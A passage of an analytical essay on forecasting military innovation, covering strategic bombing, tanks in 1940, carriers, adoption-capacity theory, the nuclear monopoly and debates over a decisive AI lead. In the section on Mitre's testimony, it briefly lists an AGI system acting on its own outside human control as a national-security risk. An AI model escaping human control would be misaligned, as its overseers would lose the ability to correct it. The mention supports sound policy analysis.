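Germany was a harder test of Douhet's ideas than Britain, because the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) sent teams to several hundred German plants, cities and areas and questioned surviving leaders. It found that British raids on cities did not substantially affect war production before the autumn of 1944. In the ten cities it examined most closely, output usually recovered within weeks. Many factories escaped the worst damage because they stood on the edges of cities. German industry also had spare capacity, since much of it worked only one shift a day. The German air force accepted 15,596 new aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944.

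Accuracy turned out to matter a great deal. For precision raids, the American air forces defined the target area as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet around the aiming point. This was about 50 percent larger in area than Douhet's standard target, but only about 20 percent of bombs fell inside it. Bombs that hit a factory often wrecked the building but left the machine tools usable. Douhet had wanted to destroy each target in one attack, but the Allies attacked the synthetic oil plant at Leuna 22 times with 18,328 tons of bombs, and it still produced an average of 9 percent of its capacity.

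The survey's findings on morale partly support Douhet. Bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and left 7.5 million homeless. Germans lost faith in their leaders and in victory, and in the survey's assessment they would have voted to end the war if they could. Bombing did make people want peace, as Douhet predicted, but he was wrong that this would end the war, because people in a police state had no way to turn that wish into policy, and most kept going to work.

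Even so, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe". Attacks on synthetic oil plants cut their output from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944. Attacks on railways and canals then disorganised the whole economy. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Air power also protected the invasion of France and helped defeat the German submarines.

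The survey's backers in the American air forces wanted a separate service after the war, which is a reason for some caution about the word "decisive". However, its mostly civilian directors were frank about the failures, and the oil figures come from German records. The directors used "decisive" to mean that armies could not have won as they did without command of the air, whereas Douhet meant that armies would hardly be needed. A forecast made in 1921 that bombers would decide the next great war could therefore reasonably be judged right or wrong, depending on which meaning is used.

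British forecasters also misjudged what Germany wanted its bombers for. Germany had built its air force mainly to support the army in short campaigns, and the air force's leaders put little emphasis on destroying an enemy's economy. The British estimates instead described what a force built to attack cities might do.

### Tanks in May 1940

Someone who compared tank numbers in spring 1940 would probably have expected France to beat Germany. Chris Intel Corner (2013), a history blog, lists 2,582 tanks in Germany's ten panzer (armoured) divisions and, citing the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a history column from a games company, gives over 3,200 French and about 2,400 German tanks. Britain and Belgium also had tanks. The two German figures probably differ because the blog's total includes 154 command vehicles.

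German tanks were no better than French ones. Of Germany's 2,582 tanks, 57 percent were small Panzer Is, armed only with machine guns, or Panzer IIs, with a light 20 mm cannon. Only 24 percent were the more capable Panzer IIIs and IVs. Many French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns. According to *A Clash of Military Cultures*, France had also led in tank development and motor vehicles in the 1920s. Yet France signed an armistice six weeks after Germany attacked on 10 May.

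Radio is part of the explanation. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* points out that a German commander could redirect a moving column by voice, as Heinz Guderian, a leading advocate of armoured forces, had planned. French tanks other than command tanks often lacked a radio, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. In some French models the commander also had to fire the gun, which left him less time to watch the battle.

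The two armies also organised their tanks differently. Germany had concentrated its tanks in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers. France formed its first heavy armoured division only after the fall of Poland in autumn 1939. By May 1940 it had three, with a fourth still forming, but no settled doctrine for using them. Many of its other tanks were assigned to support infantry. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which commanders controlled each step of the advance from the rear. According to Small Wars Journal, they relied on field telephones and couriers, which were adequate only against an enemy moving at walking pace.

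These were reasonable choices given what France had learned. It had won the last war with firepower and careful planning, and it expected to fight the next with short-service conscripts, who needed simple plans. Doughty, a US Army officer and historian, argues that this reliance on citizen-soldiers and a defensive strategy contributed significantly to the quick defeat. Robert Citino writes in *Why did the French and British Armies perform so abysmally* that Germans had plenty of reasons to discard their old methods after losing in 1918. He calls this answer simplistic but partly correct.

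Doctrine and radios did not make Germany's victory inevitable. Seven of the ten panzer divisions, with about two-thirds of the tanks, went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest with few good roads. Their columns queued there for days and would have been easy targets for a determined air attack. In *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze says that Germany had a narrow advantage in the air only because it committed its whole air force to the opening assault, at "astonishingly high risk". By the end of June, Germany had lost 839 tanks, nearly a third of the number it started with.

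The German army did not have a finished theory of lightning war either. The American bombing survey, which interviewed surviving German leaders in 1945, described a long-standing plan to win through lightning campaigns. Frieser rejects that account. According to Weapons and Warfare's summary, he argues that Blitzkrieg emerged haphazardly from the French campaign, which surprised the Germans as much as it did the French. The High Command tried several times to slow the tanks down, which suggests that rapid armoured advances were not its settled plan. Guderian's radios show that some officers had prepared carefully for mobile war, but their superiors did not yet trust the idea.

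An analyst in April 1940 who had counted radios, complete armoured divisions and recent large exercises would have made a better forecast than one who counted tanks, but neither could have been confident that Germany would win in six weeks. Historians have only one outcome to explain, so they can easily mistake every German choice for a cause of success and every French choice for a cause of failure. If an air raid had blocked the Ardennes roads, historians might now cite the same German choices as examples of recklessness by tank generals.

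### How carriers became the main striking force

Britain had a clear lead in carriers in September 1918, when it commissioned HMS Argus, the first with a full-length flight deck. But that April the government had merged the army's and navy's air services into the Royal Air Force, which took over about 55,000 naval personnel. For most of the next two decades the navy ran the ships while the air force controlled the aircraft. Air force leaders cared more about bombers, and the navy had lost many of the officers who would have argued for carriers from within. The navy regained full control of its aircraft only in 1939, and its main torpedo bomber that year was still a biplane, the Swordfish.

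British crews also moved each aircraft down to the hangar soon after it landed, so the size of the hangar limited how many a carrier could operate. HMS Illustrious, completed in 1940, initially carried about 36 aircraft, partly because its hangar was armoured. American carriers of the period carried about twice as many.

American officers learned the value of massed air attacks partly from war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where they moved model fleets across a floor under fixed rules. In the early 1920s the games suggested that many aircraft attacking at once would do far more damage than the same number arriving in small groups. Joseph Reeves taught tactics there before taking command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925. He made the crew of the Langley, a prototype carrier converted from a coal ship, launch and land aircraft faster and park them on deck. Within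 a few years the Langley went from operating about 14 aircraft to about 42, which tripled its striking power with almost no change to the ship.

Full-scale exercises tested the idea at sea. In January 1929 the carrier Saratoga left the main fleet with a single cruiser and launched a mock strike on the Panama Canal at dawn. Umpires ruled that its aircraft had destroyed the locks. In February 1932 aircraft from the Saratoga and the Lexington made a surprise mock attack on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning.

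These results did not settle the argument. Umpires also ruled that the enemy had sunk the Saratoga later on the day of its raid, so officers who thought carriers too fragile to operate without battleships could cite the same exercise. Congress was still hedging in July 1940, when it authorised 18 carriers and seven more battleships, though the Navy never completed the battleships.

Japan learned from a British mission in 1921 and completed its first carrier the next year. Its planners at first wanted carriers to scout and to weaken the enemy before the battleships fought. War with China from 1937 gave its naval airmen practice in large coordinated raids, and in April 1941 Japan put its main carriers under a single command. That December, six of them launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor, sinking four battleships. Later that month, Japan still commissioned the Yamato, the largest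 battleship ever built. By June 1942, after the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway, carriers were clearly the main striking force of both navies.

In November 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor, 21 Swordfish aircraft from the British carrier Illustrious put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. But Britain had neither the aircraft nor the practice to mount such an attack with several carriers at once.

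The delay was also partly technical. Carrier aircraft of 1918 were light and carried small loads. A sceptic in 1920 had good reason to say that they could not sink a modern battleship at sea, and would have been wrong only to assume that engines would stop improving.

### What adoption-capacity theory predicts

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) offers a general explanation for differences like these. Horowitz argues that once other states know an innovation exists, how it spreads depends mainly on financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is the cost of buying or building the innovation and keeping it in use. Organisational capital is a force's capacity to change its recruitment, training and operations to suit the innovation.

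The more of either an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads. Which of the two it requires helps determine who gains. Expensive innovations favour rich states and reinforce their lead. Innovations that require major reorganisation can hurt rich states with rigid bureaucracies and help smaller, more flexible rivals. They also tend to give the first successful adopter a longer advantage, because other forces can buy equipment more easily than they can copy habits and training. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* and Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book, set out how his cases fit:

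| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | Very high | Very high | Few navies adopted it |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Modest | A few states built them, which widened the gap with the rest |
| All-big-gun battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, which had an old fleet to replace |
| Suicide bombing | Very low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the older Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

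Most countries with navies never tried to copy the American carrier force. They bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to sink carriers, or allied themselves with the United States. A forecaster who measured the importance of carriers by how many countries owned them would therefore have missed most of their effect.

Horowitz measures organisational capital by how broadly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is, according to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies. He counts age from the last regime change or defeat in a major war. This measure of age fits Germany's victory over France in 1940 rather well, since Germany had been through both and France had won its last great war. It fits carriers less well, because the US Navy learned faster than Britain's even though neither country had recently changed its regime or lost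 a major war. Experiments explain that difference better than age does, and so might industrial strength, a rival explanation of who benefits from new technology.

A more awkward problem is that Horowitz judges how much organisational capital an innovation requires by how much the first adopter had. This works for past innovations, but a forecaster trying to identify the first adopter of a future AI system does not yet have that information.

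### The objection from tactical incentives

A force may also decline an innovation because it does not need it. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli re-examine suicide bombing and argue that groups adopt it when they face technologically superior enemies they cannot reach in other ways.

They also found problems in Horowitz's analysis of 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had used suicide attacks. He calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and dissolved in 1984 counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was widely known. Young groups may therefore have adopted it because of when they formed, not because they were flexible.

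Horowitz replied in January 2015. He said his theory predicts that groups formed before 1981, when modern suicide bombing first appeared, are less likely to adopt it. He also criticised Gilli and Gilli for measuring an enemy's strength by its number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, he noted, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to how hard those targets are to reach. The vehicle data also stop in 2001, before the decade in which suicide bombing was most common.

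In *Authors' Response*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) conceded that the measure was imperfect but defended it as the best available. When they included it, the age variable was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models. They also reported that about 77 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

Gilli and Gilli's argument about founding dates is stronger than Horowitz's. His defence makes his result easier to understand, but it does not distinguish a flexible group from one that had simply seen others use the tactic. His criticism of the vehicle measure is fair, so their own explanation is only moderately well supported. None of this refutes the rest of his theory. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare, and they do not dispute his account of carriers.

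It makes sense for forecasters to consider both a country's incentive and its capacity to adopt a new weapon. A country with no ocean to cross has little reason to buy a carrier, even if it could operate one very well, so its decision not to buy one is almost no evidence of how flexible its armed forces are.

### Prototypes, exercises and AI

Today's AI prototypes, like the machines of 1918, demonstrate a capability well before anyone has worked out how best to use it. A test can show that a model can plan a supply route or find a software flaw, but not what a military staff might do with it after several years of practice. The Langley's crew learned to get three times as much striking power from the same ship, and a force that reorganised around AI agents might make a comparable gain.

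Tests can also overstate a weapon's effect. British planners applied the casualty rate from a handful of raids to attacks hundreds of times larger. Multiplying a model's success rate in a simulated network by the number of real networks is much the same calculation. The rate may hold, but defenders will react, as British fighter controllers did once they had radar.

More useful evidence would come from exercises in which a force with AI agents fights a capable opponent who is free to disrupt the agents. Repeated victories would matter most if the force then changed its units, budgets and promotions, as the US Navy gradually did. A single demonstration is much weaker evidence, especially while American forces still face obstacles to adopting AI.

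It is harder to infer how long this learning will take. Learning to use carriers took more than twenty years, but much of that time went on building ships and waiting for better engines. Software changes in weeks, and a staff can run thousands of simulated battles in the time the players at Newport took to finish one. This is a good reason not to treat twenty years as the normal delay for AI. But simulated battles depend on rules that people have to write. The Newport players had to guess how much damage a bomb would do to a ship, and nobody could check their guesses properly until 1942.

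Adoption-capacity theory's forecast for AI depends on what forces need to own. If they can rent good models cheaply, cost will matter little, and the advantage should go to whichever forces reorganise best, including small ones. If serious military use requires huge data centres under national control, the richest states should keep their lead for longer. Analysts who expect a permanent winner usually have in mind a stronger advantage than either of these. Their favourite precedent is the atomic bomb, which only one country has used in war, when no other country had one.

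## Nuclear weapons and the argument for a decisive first-mover advantage

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Scientists predicted the weapon, the end of the monopoly and nuclear deterrence well before each arrived. Officials were much worse at predicting when a rival would catch up. The monopoly also gave the United States less power over the Soviet Union than people who expect a permanent winner in AI might assume.

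### Predicting the bomb in 1940

In *Memorandum on the Properties of a Radioactive "Super-bomb"* (1940), Frisch and Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, explained to the British government how an atomic bomb could work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), this was the first technical account of nuclear weapons and their implications to reach senior officials on either side of the Atlantic. It led to the British programme that later merged with the American Manhattan Project.

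Their idea was to separate out uranium-235, a light form of the metal that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. Above a critical size, the reaction grows until the lump explodes.

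Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at about one pound. They assumed that each nucleus has a target area of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. On that assumption, a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it hits a nucleus, and a critical sphere has a radius of 2.1 centimetres and weighs 600 grams. The real target area is about eight times smaller, so neutrons travel further and the sphere must be larger. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, which magnified the error. Other simplifications partly offset it, but the true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times the 600 grams they calculated.

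This made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. Frisch and Peierls thought separating the uranium might take several months in the best case, in a plant small enough to escape notice. The Manhattan Project took about three years and employed more than 100,000 people. Frisch and Peierls did name the critical size as their one real uncertainty and proposed experiments to settle it. Their mistake may have helped the project, since a government at war might have ignored a proposal that needed 50 kilograms of a material nobody had yet separated.

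In their 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls correctly predicted that an atomic bomb could be built. They thought the deaths of civilians might make it unsuitable for Britain to use, but in July 1945 Britain consented to its use against Japan. They were right about deterrence, arguing that no shelter could protect a large population, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They concluded that Britain had to start work at once, because it would be too late once Germany was known to have the weapon.

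Many people now give the same reason for racing to AGI. The danger behind it in 1940 never materialised, because Germany did not come close to building a bomb. Frisch and Peierls recognised that the danger might not be real, and suggested watching uranium mining in occupied Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the inventor of the best isotope separation method. These were good capability indicators because a bomb programme needed both ore and experts.

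### How long the monopoly would last

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago considered what would happen after the war. The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report after the committee's chair, physicist James Franck, warned that the bomb could not remain an American secret weapon for more than a few years because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts.

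The committee also estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even with the United States if it kept working hard (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, so the estimate of three or four years was accurate if "overcome" meant building one bomb. The estimate of eight or ten years was too short if "draw even" meant matching the size of the American arsenal, since the Soviet Union did not have more warheads than the United States until the late 1970s.

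Other Americans gave very different dates. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, told the secretary of war in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Its analysts repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

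The scientists had a better reason for their forecast than Groves had for his, although with guesses ranging from three years to 20, someone was bound to be nearly right. Groves relied on the scarcity of high-grade uranium ore, which he had tried to buy up around the world, and he underestimated how much the Soviet Union could find in its own territory and in eastern Europe. The scientists relied on the fact that physicists everywhere understood fission. They were also somewhat lucky, because spies inside the Manhattan Project probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

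### From the idea of deterrence to forces that could retaliate

The strategist Bernard Brodie stated the main idea of nuclear deterrence in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). Until then, he wrote, the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The first step was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack, an ability now called a second-strike capability.

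When only one country had nuclear weapons, Brodie predicted that the chief purpose of armed forces would be to avert wars, and that they would have almost no other useful purpose. This was a remarkably good forecast about nuclear war, but it was less accurate about other wars, since the United States went on to fight large conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam.

Forces that fitted Brodie's idea took much longer to develop. In the early 1950s a RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers on their overseas bases. The Navy began developing the Polaris missile in 1956, and the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960, 14 years after his book. The Soviet Union had no comparable submarine force until the late 1960s. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, did not make "assured destruction" an official measure of how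 many weapons were enough until the mid-1960s.

Part of the delay was technical, because in 1946 nobody had a nuclear-powered submarine or a missile that could be launched safely from one. Once the Navy had a clear requirement and plenty of money, it needed only about four years. A forecaster in 1946 could therefore have known what a stable nuclear force should be able to do, but not what it would look like or whether either side would have one before the next crisis.

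### What the American monopoly achieved

Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still dispute how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

The monopoly had much less visible effect on the Soviet Union. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States flew B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes or invading western Europe, but nobody can be sure what he would have done without it.

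The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, few aircraft that could deliver them and, for a time, hardly any bombs ready for use. The Soviet army might have overrun western Europe before such an arsenal could stop it. Anyone who expects more from an AI monopoly can fairly point to this weakness, because the leader in AI might be able to copy its systems by the million, whereas the leader in atomic weapons had to produce uranium and plutonium slowly.

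Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher famous for his pacifism, proposed striking the Soviet Union. The United States did not do so, and a forecast that it would fully exploit its lead would have been wrong about both its intentions and its arsenal.

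### The argument for a decisive AI lead

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower the rest. The argument has five premises:

1. AI takes over AI research, so progress accelerates and the leader pulls further ahead.
2. The leader turns better AI into better weapons before its rivals can.
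3. Those weapons can defeat any rival, including one that would retaliate with nuclear weapons.
4. Rivals cannot copy, steal or sabotage the leader's AI in time.
5. The leader keeps control of its AI and is willing to exploit its advantage.

Fast progress alone is not enough to support the first premise. If AI capability doubles every six months on both sides and the follower is a year behind, the leader is always four times as capable. The ratio grows only if more capable AI shortens the doubling time or if the leader slows its rival. Amadori and colleagues describe a version in which the pace of progress depends only on how good the best AI is at research. That would increase the ratio, but shortages of computing power or electricity could prevent this unless AI relieves them too.

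Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for the next two premises in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

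Aschenbrenner's arithmetic works for a long lead. If AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of technology, about the gap in the Gulf War, but a six-month lead amounts to only five. For six months to amount to 20 years, progress would have to run 40 times faster than normal, or a century in two and a half years. Aschenbrenner says a lead of mere months might be enough, but he relies on a sudden jump from human-level to superhuman AI, and especially on superhuman hacking. This is a stronger assumption, and it matters because the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American ones by only months.

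The Gulf War is also a weak precedent for the third premise. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the lopsided result required Iraqi mistakes as well as American technology.

Aschenbrenner answers the nuclear objection. In his strongest scenario, better sensors find submarines and mobile missile launchers, while swarms of mouse-sized drones slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survives. The leader could then disarm a nuclear power without suffering many casualties.

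Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", in which one state can shape the world as it likes, from the lesser outcome of "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has overwhelming superiority below the nuclear level. Subnuclear dominance is considerably more plausible because it does not require defeating a nuclear deterrent.

Other advocates focus on computers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a model that does the work of a million elite programmers at the touch of a button. His testimony drew on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The first of the paper's five problems is a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. This is a narrower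 goal than disabling the enemy's nuclear forces, though an attacker might hope to do both.

Mitre's other four problems do not depend on one state winning a race:

- Militaries that adopt AGI widely could shift the global balance of power.
- AGI could teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- An AGI system could act on its own, outside human control.
- The race itself could make countries more likely to fight.

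He cites Horowitz's research to argue that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. This weighs against the idea that a wonder weapon would give its inventor a decisive advantage, unless the weapon is software that a military can use without reorganising.

### Fearon's case for lasting nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the third premise in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war less through their size than by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, even for the United States, which has thousands more warheads.

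Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AGI could make its owner much stronger militarily without changing which side prevails in a nuclear crisis.

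To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 200 weapons and each attack has an independent 99 percent chance of success. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent it rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance that at least one weapon survives and could destroy a city. Real failures would not be independent. A single flaw in a shared command system might disable many weapons at once, which is why a cyberattack is the most worrying version of a disarming strike.

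Fearon replies that a cyberattack would probably disable weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. He also points out that nobody can test the whole operation in advance. This seems right, and it should frighten any leader considering such an attack. The attacker could test parts of it, for instance by tracking its own submarines or breaking into copies of enemy software. But even if those tests succeeded, the attacker would not know whether thousands of steps would work together against an enemy trying to hide.

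He also argues that some things are unpredictable even for a superintelligence. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the result from the information it has. Randomisation protects future choices much better than it protects weapons. A submarine captain can choose each day's course at random, but this helps only if the search leaves gaps, because no prediction is needed once a sensor has found the submarine.

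An attacker's lack of information protects the defender better when the defender can add to it. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder. Intractability results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so they do not rule out a good approximate answer in an easier one. They therefore offer little reassurance to a country with few submarines and no decoys.

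### Whether countermeasures would be ready in time

Most of Fearon's replies take the form of a threat and an answer to it. Each answer works only if the defender has it in place before the attack:

| Threat | Fearon's answer | What the defender needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds submarines, launchers and bombers | Decoys, hiding places and bombers kept in the air | Practised crews for quick dispersal, and years to build more submarines |
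| AI breaks into nuclear command systems | Cut them off from outside networks and use printed random codes | New procedures, and confidence that no intruder is already inside |
| AI makes missile defence nearly perfect | Hypersonic missiles, undersea drones or smuggled bombs | New weapons, or bombs already hidden near their targets |
| AI brainwashes or blackmails leaders | None that he can name | Unknown |

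Two past cases suggest how long a defender might take to respond. The US took about four years to develop Polaris, under great pressure. Fearon links Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo that can bypass missile defences, partly to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but Russia did not unveil it until 2018. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into two years, a defender working at either pace would be too late.

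The attacker also faces delays. Building thousands of interceptors per missile requires factories, launch sites and trained crews, and satellites can see many of these. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design needs thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests before a force can use it. AI might shorten this process for both sides. The attacker therefore has a window to attack only if it can build and trust its weapons before the defender can notice and respond.

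The window looks narrow for drones and missile defences because the preparations would be so large. It looks wider for a cyberattack, which needs little new hardware and works best if nobody notices it. Fearon says he does not know whether AI could disable an enemy's military networks while protecting its owner's. He thinks that if it could, conventional operations would benefit greatly, at least for a while.

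The fastest countermeasures are also the most dangerous. A threatened state could plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, give more people authority to launch, or automate the decision. It could do any of these much sooner than it could build a new submarine. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence may be risky and expensive. His argument therefore gives more support to the forecast that no state could safely disarm another than to the forecast that states could preserve deterrence safely.

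He expects the worst effects of AGI on security to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to biological or chemical weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust. He thinks two of the five problems that Mitre and Predd list, the wonder weapon and the shift in global power, are too unlikely to justify an arms race. He offers no considered view on AI systems that escape control.

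### Why a false belief could still start a war

Leaders act on their expectations, which may be wrong. Mitre told senators that perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the most likely route from an AI race to war is a preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress. The attacker might bomb data centres, sabotage chip factories, hack models or assassinate researchers. It would need only to believe that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

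Mueller sets out three ways to discourage such an attack. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rival that it has nothing to fear. Protection and reassurance can conflict, because hardening data centres makes an attack less promising but removes a vulnerability that might have reassured the rival. Threats of retaliation work poorly against a saboteur who expects to remain unidentified.

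Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from pursuing dominance through AI. Each state would expect its rivals to disable any such project, and so would not start one. For this to work, states must be able to recognise these projects, sabotage them, and avoid escalating further. Mueller's analysis gives reasons to doubt all three, especially since small attacks can grow into larger wars.

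History suggests that open attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's AI would be rare. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Mueller thinks that leaders usually avoid large risks they can see, and that China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it. But he cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because its prospects without one seemed even worse.

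Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a more worried conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They see three dangers for a state that races: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the resulting AI. They accept that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely, but think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the Soviet Union gain a major advantage.

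They object to Fearon's doubt that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, arguing that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is correct but does not show that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Their best point against him is that fear of a first strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis, even if the strike would fail. Fearon himself considers this more likely than a planned attack.

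Rendall and colleagues' criticism of Aschenbrenner is stronger. He wants the United States to build a lead of about two years, spend part of it on safety and then offer China a deal. They point out that this plan requires China to wait in the meantime and the American government to care enough about safety to slow down. They also see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, although talk of a race could persuade it to start.

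Aschenbrenner describes his plan as the path the United States took with nuclear weapons, but the dates do not support this. The United States failed to secure international control of these weapons while it had a monopoly on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union helped negotiate, opened for signature in 1968, after five states had tested a bomb.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

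A nuclear test is clear evidence that a state has a working bomb. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test within three weeks. AI improves gradually, and no single event would show a government that its rival had crossed a decisive threshold. Rendall and colleagues add that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles. Gradual progress makes a sudden monopoly less likely, since rivals can anticipate much of it. It also makes miscalculation more likely, because two states could examine the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

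Nuclear bombs also need rare material. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the Franck committee thought rationing uranium ore might be the simplest form of control, because inspectors could account for what happened to it. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Many come from Taiwan, a situation Aschenbrenner compares to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, whereas no discovery has let anyone build a fission bomb without uranium or plutonium.

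Stealing a finished AI model would also give a rival more than stealing a bomb design did. Soviet spies obtained an American design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copies a finished AI model has the product itself and needs only enough chips to run it. Aschenbrenner fears such a theft, and thinks China could also steal the key algorithms, some of which a researcher could explain in an hour-long call. His warning is a good argument for better security at AI laboratories, but also against the fourth premise of a decisive lead, that rivals could not catch up in time.

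The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be civilian use. In the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that states could accept nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. AI is used in both the civilian economy and the military, often in the same form, so an inspector who saw enough to verify a limit might also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to improve existing systems across society, much as electricity did, rather than serve as a single superweapon. If they are right, a country's military gain from AI will depend on how well it uses AI across its economy, and a short lead in building the best model will matter much less.

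## Electricity and the military spread of general-purpose technologies

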